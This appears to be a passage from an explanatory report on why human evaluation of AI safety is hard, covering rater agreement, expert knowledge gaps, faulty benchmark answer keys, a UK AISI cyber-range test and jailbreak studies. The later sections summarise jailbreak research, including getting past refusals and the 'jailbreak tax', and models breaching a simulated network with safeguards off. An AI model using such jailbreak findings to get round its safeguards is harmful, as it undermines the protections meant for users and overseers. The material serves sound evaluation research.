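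*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to eight model releases. Agreement was generally strong, but for the Claude models and GPT-5, alpha was low while AC2, a coefficient less affected by how rare each rating is, was high. Evaluators mostly differed by one point on the scale when rating these models, but disagreed more widely over Mistral's models. Such a gap between the two coefficients is expected when most ratings are at the harmless end of the scale. A falling alpha may therefore mean that a newer model is behaving better, and is weak evidence that its outputs have become harder to judge.

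People can reach almost perfect agreement if they settle the definitions first. For *Code Red!* (2025), three authors discussed the labels, expanded the definitions and picked out examples before labelling 1,000 model responses to programming requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.95, and one of the main causes of the remaining disagreement was that someone had overlooked a brief warning in a long answer. But these evaluators had designed the scheme themselves, and strangers given the same written definitions might not have agreed as closely.

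### How many evaluators each output needs

If evaluators disagree, a different group might reach a different verdict about which of two models is safer. Most researchers ask between one and five people to rate each item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examine whether that is enough in *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They fix the total number of ratings and vary the number of items and the number of people who rate each one. Collecting enough ratings to try every combination would be too expensive, so they built a simulator.

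The simulator uses real ratings to estimate how opinion on an item tends to be spread. It then draws artificial ratings for as many items, and as many evaluators per item, as the researchers want. It also draws responses for two imaginary models. Model A's responses follow the same spread of opinion as the human ratings, so no model could match them better. Model B's do too, except that the simulator alters a fraction of them at random, which makes B slightly worse. A sound evaluation should rank A above B. To check whether A's lead could be due to chance, the simulator mixes the two models' responses together, which removes any real difference between them, and counts how often a lead that large still appears. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the evaluation has detected the difference.

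Pandita and colleagues fitted the simulator to five sets of ratings:

- whether 107,620 social media comments were toxic, from 17,280 people
- the 350 DICES conversations
- the offensiveness of 4,554 items, from 4,309 people in 21 countries
- two sets of labels for 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five people per tweet

The best design depended mainly on how the researchers scored the models. One method counts how often the model matches the label that most evaluators chose for an item. Another, called total variation, compares the full distribution of the evaluators' labels with the model's. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 90% of a model's responses do, they differ by 0.3, even though the majority label is the same. The table shows how often the better model scored better in simulations based on the toxicity ratings, with 2,500 ratings in total.

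| Evaluators per comment | Comments | Better model ahead, by majority label | Better model ahead, by total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With majority labels, extra evaluators per comment made the comparison worse because they helped both models match the majority, which let the weaker one catch up, and left fewer comments to compare. With ten comments, the two models presumably often tie. With total variation, five evaluators per comment did worse than one or 250, because five ratings are too few to show how opinion is spread but leave only a fifth as many comments. This is why Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five evaluators are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often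 takes more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, an earlier paper from the same group (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that even five to ten were insufficient for many common measures.

The finding supports hiring more evaluators per item only for some evaluations. With total variation as the metric, only 500 ratings on DICES were needed to detect a somewhat larger difference between models, and the best result came from 80 evaluators per conversation, which leaves about six conversations. Six may be enough to compare two models on a familiar kind of insult, but they can't cover the range of possible harms. A red team looking for rare hazards would do better to read more outputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports rating more items, because its rankings were more stable when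 one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real evaluators along with their ratings. With one measure on DICES, the best number of evaluators per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In the toxicity data, where the same few people had rated each batch of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500.

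None of these simulations has a correct answer independent of what people think. Model A is ideal because it reproduces the evaluators' opinions, including any mistakes. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not checked their recommendations against new ratings, which their laboratory could not afford to collect.

### Disagreement over values and error about facts

Treating the spread of opinion as the truth makes sense for some disagreements. Two people may understand a chatbot's joke about a politician equally well and still differ over whether the chatbot should have told it. A developer who records only the majority view loses the information that a large minority would object. But if the chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together and two evaluators disagree about whether they are, one evaluator is wrong, and a 60–40 split among people who don't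 know the answer does not measure the danger. A rough test for telling these cases apart is whether the evaluators would still disagree if they knew all the relevant facts.

Evaluators may also disagree because they are answering different questions, such as whether an output breaks policy or whether it would work. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, recommends a different remedy for each cause of disagreement. The organisation should correct plain oversights, rewrite the scoring criteria if they left something out, and settle disputes about its priorities itself instead of letting hired reviewers decide policy by majority vote.

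In real data, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincerely held beliefs from careless ratings, poor task design and low-quality items. The crowd in DICES may have rated so many conversations safe because they tolerate more than the experts do, or because they missed implications that the experts caught. Carelessness alone is unlikely to have produced errors so heavily in one direction. The experts write the company's guidelines for evaluators, so they may also have been applying rules that the crowd had never seen. Each explanation calls for a different response, but researchers can't tell from the labels alone which is right.

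### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated judgements of the same thing give the same result, and *validity* is the extent to which they measure what they are supposed to measure. Kappa measures reliability, so it can be high even when evaluators all make the same mistake, such as judging technical-sounding nonsense to be a dangerous answer.

Poor reliability limits validity. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the two evaluators gave opposite verdicts on 100, and exactly one of them was right each time. They therefore made at least 100 errors between them, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. Their agreement on the other 900 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because both may have been wrong about any of those outputs. No one can tell from the ratings alone how many of the 850 outputs that both passed were dangerous.

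Low agreement also undermines any test that uses the labels as a standard. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a non-expert and a professional annotation team reached a kappa of only 0.17 on 90 items in a study of astronomy research questions. It concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against such labels, and recommends measuring agreement between people before using their labels to score other judges. Automated graders trained on human labels can also learn the evaluators' errors.

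### Why a larger panel cannot supply missing knowledge

Taking a majority vote is a natural response to unreliable evaluators, and it works well if most of them tend to be right. Suppose five evaluators judge independently whether an output is dangerous, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

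If five evaluators judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. A larger panel raises the first figure and lowers the second. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this effect in 1785.

| Independent evaluators | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
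|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

When appearances mislead, an evaluator can be right less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A dangerous technical answer can read like a dull textbook passage, and people who lack the background to see what it would enable will mostly judge it safe.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose 10% of outputs are technical, and evaluators judge 40% of those correctly and 73% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A panel of five raises accuracy to 88% on the ordinary outputs but lowers it to 32% on the technical ones. Overall accuracy rises to 82%, even though the panel is more likely than a single evaluator to be wrong about the outputs that may matter most.

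These calculations assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently, but often they won't, because they have read the same guidelines, looked up the same web page or picked up the same popular misconception. Suppose each evaluator is still right 70% of the time, but on one output in five they all share a misconception that makes them wrong. On the remaining outputs, each is independently right 87.5% of the time. A panel of five is then right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and no panel, however large, can exceed 80%.

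Shared mistakes also make unanimous verdicts much less reliable. If the five evaluators were independent and each right 70% of the time, only about 1.4% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. With the shared misconception, about a third would be wrong. Tallam describes one way such errors can arise. In an experiment, crowdworkers who saw an AI model's suggested label became more confident and moved towards the suggestion. If a whole panel sees the same suggestion, they may all make the same error.

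DICES suggests that adding evaluators does little by itself to bring a crowd into agreement with experts. Each conversation already has 104 ratings, so another hundred people from the same population would probably change few of the majority labels, and the crowd would still disagree with the experts about roughly a third of the conversations. The experts may not be right, but the disagreement does not come from having too few evaluators.

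In red teaming by Ganguli and colleagues, some crowdworkers asked the models for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine. The researchers could not tell whether these workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. They proposed bringing in specialist organisations and letting crowdworkers flag conversations that only an expert could assess. Flagging would work only if crowdworkers recognised when they knew too little to judge an answer.

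## When recognising danger takes expert knowledge

Flagging also depends on the employer. Until late 2024, contract workers who rated the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot could skip a question that fell far outside their expertise. Google then told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to stop allowing this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report about internal guidance.

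SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* recounts a Guardian story in which AI workers complained of having to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge. They also described unclear instructions, little training and unreasonably short deadlines. The SlashGear writer, who had done similar work, also found the deadlines too short. Another Guardian story, a September 2025 investigation by Varsha Bansal, opens with a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter had approached about a job with a vague title. Casilli (2025) reproduces the passage in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

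These accounts come from people willing to complain, and they don't show how often raters make mistakes. Much of the work is about making answers more useful and doesn't involve weapons or hacking, but a wrong medical answer can also be dangerous. The Guardian found that AI summaries in Google's search results gave wrong answers about liver tests, which could lead a seriously ill person to think they are well. A rater without medical training might easily approve such an answer, because it can read as fluently as a correct one.

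### The gap between experts and capable outsiders

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents a test designed to measure how far a capable outsider with a search engine falls short of an expert. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. A specialist who had a PhD or was studying for one wrote each question. Another specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three non-experts with similar training in other fields then tried to answer the question, and could use any website but no AI chatbot.

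The experts chose the right answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The non-experts spent over half an hour on the average question and scored 34%. Guessing at random would give 25%. If people know the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guess the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

which gives *k* = 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts. So half an hour of searching left highly educated people only slightly better off than if they had guessed.

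This matters for evaluators because the non-experts only had to recognise the correct answer among three wrong ones, and they usually failed. The gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller for ordinary technical outputs, since the question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. An ordinary output also tends to come with an explanation, which gives a reader more to check than a multiple-choice option does.

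In the original tests, the best system, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. By late 2025 Google was reporting about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro on a subset of 198 questions that both experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. A non-expert reading either model's answers could not reliably tell the correct ones from the errors, even though most of GPT-4's were wrong and most of Gemini's were right.

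### Models that outscore specialists

It is no longer safe to assume that expert virologists know more than the models they evaluate, so hiring experts may not be enough. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when compared with each on the questions that expert had received.

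The experts' 22.1% score understates how well they can judge individual statements, because each question lists several and gives credit only for picking exactly the right ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one independently with 74% accuracy, the expert will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). On the same assumptions, o3 would be right about 85% of the statements. The difference is still substantial, but a virologist who can correctly judge three statements in four still has some ability to evaluate a model's answer.

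Even so, when an expert and o3 disagree and one of them is right, it is probably o3. If their successes are independent, o3 alone is right on 0.438 × 0.779 = 34% of questions and the expert alone on 0.221 × 0.562 = 12%, so o3 is right in 73% of the cases where exactly one of them is. If the two tend to succeed on the same questions, that percentage is even higher. An expert who overrules the model whenever it contradicts their own first answer would therefore introduce more errors than they correct.

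The UK AI Security Institute found a similar reversal with open-ended questions. It wrote more than 280 questions in biology and as many in chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or comparable professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the best model's biology score was 40% lower than the experts', which works out at about 23%. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by October 2025 the best model's score was 60% higher than theirs (about 61%).

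| Test | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all questions | Experts 65%, non-experts 34% | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, in the experts' own specialities | 43.8% (o3, 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute, biology | 38% | About 61% (best model to October 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute, chemistry | 48% | Above 48% |

The institute's questions range widely and a PhD covers a narrow field, which may explain part of the experts' shortfall. Its panel could also include people whose experience was in biosecurity policy. A developer who sends each output to the right specialist should do better than these averages suggest, though the virology results show that doing so doesn't always close the gap. In cybersecurity, the institute grades tasks by the experience they normally require. Models succeeded at just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024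 and about half by late 2025, and in 2025 one model completed a task that typically requires more than ten years' experience.

All this supports part of Ahmad and colleagues' warning about knowledge. Models now produce answers that many professionals could not have produced. But the people in these tests answered questions rather than judging what a model had written. A direct test of the warning would have the same evaluators assess outputs from successive models, to see whether they recognised fewer of the dangerous outputs from later models.

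### Checking against producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, an evaluator who could not have written a program can run it, and one who doesn't know the literature can look up whether a cited paper exists. Seeing a proposed answer can also remind evaluators of knowledge they would not have thought to use. A virologist who scores 22% at producing answers could therefore score higher at checking them.

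How much the check helps depends on how well it separates good answers from bad. Suppose a model is right 44% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = (0.44 × 0.9) / (0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.2) ≈ 78%

If 44% of answers are correct, an evaluator who accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones raises that share to only 54% among the accepted answers. This evaluator and one who is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones might both have scored 22% on the original questions, so a developer could not decide which to hire from their test scores alone.

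An answer is harder to check when the evaluator has no quick test for it. Finding out whether a laboratory procedure works may require a laboratory, and if the procedure is dangerous, the evaluator may not be allowed or willing to try it. They then have to follow the reasoning, which can take about as much knowledge as writing it. Longer answers are also harder to check. If an answer has 20 steps that must all be right, and an evaluator judges each step correctly 95% of the time, they have a 36% chance of judging all 20 correctly.

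Claims that something is absent are also hard to check. An evaluator can test a model's report of a software flaw by trying to trigger the flaw. A single counterexample would refute a report that the software has no flaws, but confirming that report means repeating the whole search. An evaluator would face the same problem with a model's assurance that a proposed experiment carries no risk.

An evaluator also has to know that there is a risk to check for. A person may confirm every fact in an answer about an obscure virus without realising what those facts would let someone do.

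Better models make the work easier in one respect. An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right can assume that it is. That assumption would have been wrong about 77% of the time with the 2022 model in the institute's biology test, and about 39% of the time with the best model of 2025. If a request is openly about a weapon, treating every detailed answer as accurate is a precaution that takes little effort and causes fewer false alarms as models improve. It doesn't help with the answer about the obscure virus, which the evaluator had no reason to suspect.

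### When the answer key is wrong

To measure how well evaluators recognise errors, somebody must already know which outputs are correct. For hard scientific questions, experts usually provide the answer keys, which can also contain mistakes. The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, collected from many contributors. It includes only questions that leading models had failed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent just a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

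*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, carried out the audit after noticing some puzzling answers while trying its own software on the exam. It used an AI research tool together with independent specialists. Peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

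One question was how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard as allowing one hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules, and an outside expert agreed. FutureHouse suspected that an online slide presentation had caused the confusion, and noted that AI research tools tend to repeat the one-hour answer. An evaluator who checked the official answer with such a tool could therefore have found it confirmed.

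Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to collect wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models answer 70% of the sound questions correctly. The filter removes those 70%. It removes hardly any of the faulty questions, say 5%, because a model that gives the true answer will appear to have failed. The share of faulty questions among those that remain is

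(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 14%

If models improve until they answer 90% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 33%, even though the contributors are as careful as before. These figures are invented, but anyone who builds tests by looking for questions that the latest model gets wrong will face the same effect.

Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning another expert review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and added the result to their paper. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues describe this as normal for tests at this level and point out that doctors often disagree about complex questions. They also report that the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

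Requiring more reviewers to object before an answer is flagged reduces false alarms but misses more wrong answers. Suppose three reviewers each object to 5% of sound answers and 70% of wrong ones, and that their errors are independent. If one objection is enough, they flag 14% of the sound answers and 97% of the wrong ones. If two must object, they flag under 1% of the sound answers but only 78% of the wrong ones. Requiring two objections may be reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer might prefer to re-examine a possibly dangerous output whenever one expert objects.

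In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole test with the help of outside specialists and AI models, and their own experts at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs affected only the explanation or the wording of the question, so not all 1,143 had incorrect answers.

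The explanations were less reliable than the answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had an invalid answer and 66% had an invalid explanation. An evaluator who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that its conclusion is wrong, at least if models make the same kind of errors as these experts. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the checkers mostly couldn't decide whether the answers were right.

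One of the repaired questions concerned a way of speeding up language models. A draft model proposes pieces of text and a target model accepts or rejects each of them, and the question asked what share the target would accept if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 1, because computer chips carry out the two models' calculations in slightly different ways. The textbook rule gives

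acceptance rate = min(1, target's probability / draft's probability) = 1

since the two probabilities are equal. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. The original author knew the hardware well and had answered a question about real machines, whereas the checkers took it to be about the method in theory. The disagreement was partly over what the question meant.

The corrections changed the models' scores a great deal. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on the whole test, and from 14% to 52% on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. So many of the answers marked wrong under the old key were defensible. But some of the rise may be circular, because the checkers compared the official answers with those of several leading models and could consider repairs that models had proposed. This may have moved the new key towards the answers models tend to give.

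An error rate this high limits what anyone can learn about evaluators. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, an evaluator who makes no mistakes will score only 82%, and one who shares the question writers' misconceptions may score higher. The problem gets worse when the model is more capable than the experts who write the key.

### A result that takes little knowledge to verify

In cybersecurity, evaluators can often test a model without an expert judging its answers, by giving it a target and checking whether it reaches it. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest test of this kind, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months building the test with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the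 design.

Unlike earlier tests of this type, Zero Energy had no weakness that the designers had planted for the model to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers had looked for a complete route to the goal and found none. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

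The Astra models succeeded by doing research. The institute's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, describes them as forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems, and the institute had not seen such behaviour in its earlier tests. Following the work step by step would take a specialist with a lot of time, since half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts lasted longer than about 15 hours.

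Yet nobody had to follow what the model did to know whether it had succeeded. Its goal was to recover the *hash*, or scrambled form, in which Windows stores the password of a particular administrator account. The model had to submit the correct hash, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* explains, and the institute already knew it. A hash of this type has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so there is practically no chance of guessing it, whereas someone who knows nothing can get a quarter of the GPQA questions right by guessing.

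A clear result also makes the statistics simple. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, its chance of success on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. If the 12 successes were instead essays that an expert had marked as "probably correct", the calculation would also have to allow for the marker's mistakes.

The matching hash shows that the model obtained the credential, but judging how much that mattered still took expert knowledge. A fault in the network's router let the models reach internal systems directly from their starting point, though without a password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a statement in which the institute acknowledges that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got partway in.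 The institute's review had missed the fault, and an automatic comparison of hashes could not have revealed it, because the hash is the same whichever route the model takes.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against many real companies. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching the network. But the institute gave the models no human help, and it describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

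Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concluded that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He also cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. His assessment leaves a wide range of possibilities for how dangerous the models are, even though nobody disputes that they succeeded in the test.

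This kind of check also works only for harms that someone has defined as a target beforehand. The institute could compare two hashes because it had decided months earlier what an intruder would want. If a model had found another way to damage the fictional company, an evaluator would have had to notice it in the record of the model's actions and understand why it was dangerous.

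## Whether a dangerous-looking answer would help anyone do harm

A detailed answer to a request about a weapon may still be useless because it is wrong or incomplete, adds nothing to what a textbook says, or calls for skills the requester lacks. An expert can find errors and omissions by reading the answer, but even a perfect reader could not judge the risk from the answer alone, because the risk also depends on whether the requester could use the information.

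### Answers that comply without helping

Many early papers on jailbreaks counted an attack as a success whenever the model did not refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this exaggerates the danger. One earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the attack, read the answers to the end, and found them mostly empty or incoherent.

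They built a benchmark of 313 requests that the major developers all forbid, with an AI grader that looks at more than refusal. The grader records whether the model refused, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

To test the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple program that searches for refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success scored the answers an average of 0.48 higher than people did. The new grader scored them 0.01 higher, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 lower.

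A useless answer could mean that the model never had the knowledge, or that the jailbreak had made it perform worse. The researchers separated these explanations by testing 37 jailbreaks on questions the models would have answered anyway. They used the jailbreaks on a model without safety training and on harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

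The new score is still a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the grader's instructions, which are to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when unsure. A wrong answer can therefore get the top score if it is detailed and the grader misses the error. The human ratings offer little protection, because the five raters came from a data-labelling company and could have missed the same errors.

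Souly and colleagues limited the problem by choosing requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. The answers are therefore easy to check, but even a perfect score indicates very little uplift, since an attacker could have looked up the answer in the same time.

### The jailbreak tax

With truly dangerous requests, it takes an expert to say how good an answer is, and the expert also needs to know what the model would have written without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy of these answers with that of the original model:

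jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The researchers left out refusals when they calculated accuracy after jailbreaking, so the jailbreak tax measures only how much worse the answers became. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded sums to trigger it, changing "1 + 1" to "1 bomb + 1 bomb". They also tested a version with unicorns in place of bombs to check that strange wording alone was not causing the mistakes.

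The loss of accuracy varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut this to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%, while others barely reduced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy. How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict the quality of the answers it obtained. In one example, a jailbroken model showed full working for a problem about smuggled cargo but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20, which would have misled a reader who took the detailed working as a sign of competence.

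Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in larger Llama models, but tests on newer models had a different result. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length, and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing accuracy when they argue that a model is safe to release.

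Jailbreaking still makes models worse at some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore answer questions nearly as well as usual but help much less with a project. Zhu and colleagues studied one company's models on harmless questions, and most of their jailbreaks would not get past the company's current monitoring models. The averages therefore don't describe what a typical attacker would get.

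An evaluator who assumed that jailbroken answers were poor would often have been right in 2024. With a leading model in 2026, the quality of these answers depends much more on the jailbreak. If a red team's clumsy jailbreak produces a confused answer, the evaluator learns little about what a better attacker would get. The accurate answers that the UK AI Security Institute extracted with its own jailbreaks are a better guide.

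### Measuring uplift between groups

Researchers can measure uplift by randomly assigning volunteers to use either ordinary tools alone or the same tools plus a model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

The same result can look large or small depending on whether researchers report the ratio between success rates or the difference. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, people are five times as likely to succeed, but only four more in every hundred do. If it raises the rate from 50% to 90%, people are only 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but 40 more in every hundred do. The extra successes matter more than the ratio when many people attempt a harm, but even four more per hundred attempts could be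 intolerable if the harm is catastrophic.

Vaccaro and colleagues, who proposed the uplift ratio and complained that red teaming stops once harmful content appears, recommend adding a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and models achieved something together or people merely copied out what the model wrote. The framework measures this with a second ratio:

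*S* = performance of people with the model / performance of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better

A value below 1 means that the person and the model together did worse than one of them would have done alone. This can easily happen with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63–6.87), but the models often did better alone than with a novice. An evaluator who judged the models' own answers would therefore have overestimated what these novices could get from them.

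Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by a common set of features and checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They give an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of strong prediction. This is a loose standard for such a serious question, because up to three quarters of the variation in performance could remain unexplained.

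They are stricter about statistics. Because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, they want a study to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. They warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. To claim that a model gives no dangerous help, a researcher should use an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

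Most earlier studies were too small to show whether a dangerous-looking answer would help anyone do harm. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes a trial whose effects were too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI also cautions that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the trial did not test whether anyone could physically build one.

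*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had volunteers without laboratory experience attempt physical work, but it was a pilot with about ten people. In a group that size, if four of five people with a model succeeded and only one of five without it did, a difference at least that large in the model's favour would still arise by chance about 10% of the time.

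### Plans that look feasible

The UK AI Security Institute tested how much leading AI models help people without a scientific background write a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used the models as for those who used only the internet (interval 2.8–7.9).

The institute judges feasibility with a rubric that scores protocols on a 10-point scale. A score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would fail. When AI models write the protocols, other AI models score them. The institute then had selected protocols tested in a laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible. The laboratory results are better evidence than a reader's opinion, but how much better depends on which protocols the institute selected. Testing only those with high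 scores could show that high scores are trustworthy, but not whether dangerous protocols had wrongly received low scores.

The figure of 4.7 is also easy to misread because it compares odds rather than success rates. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a 20% success rate gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7, though the difference is small when success is very rare. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean for different success rates with the internet alone.

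| Success rate, internet only | Success rate with a model | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The institute gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell which row applies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without them. The article also says the institute tested the capability in a laboratory, but that work checked selected protocols, whereas the odds ratio compares what people wrote.

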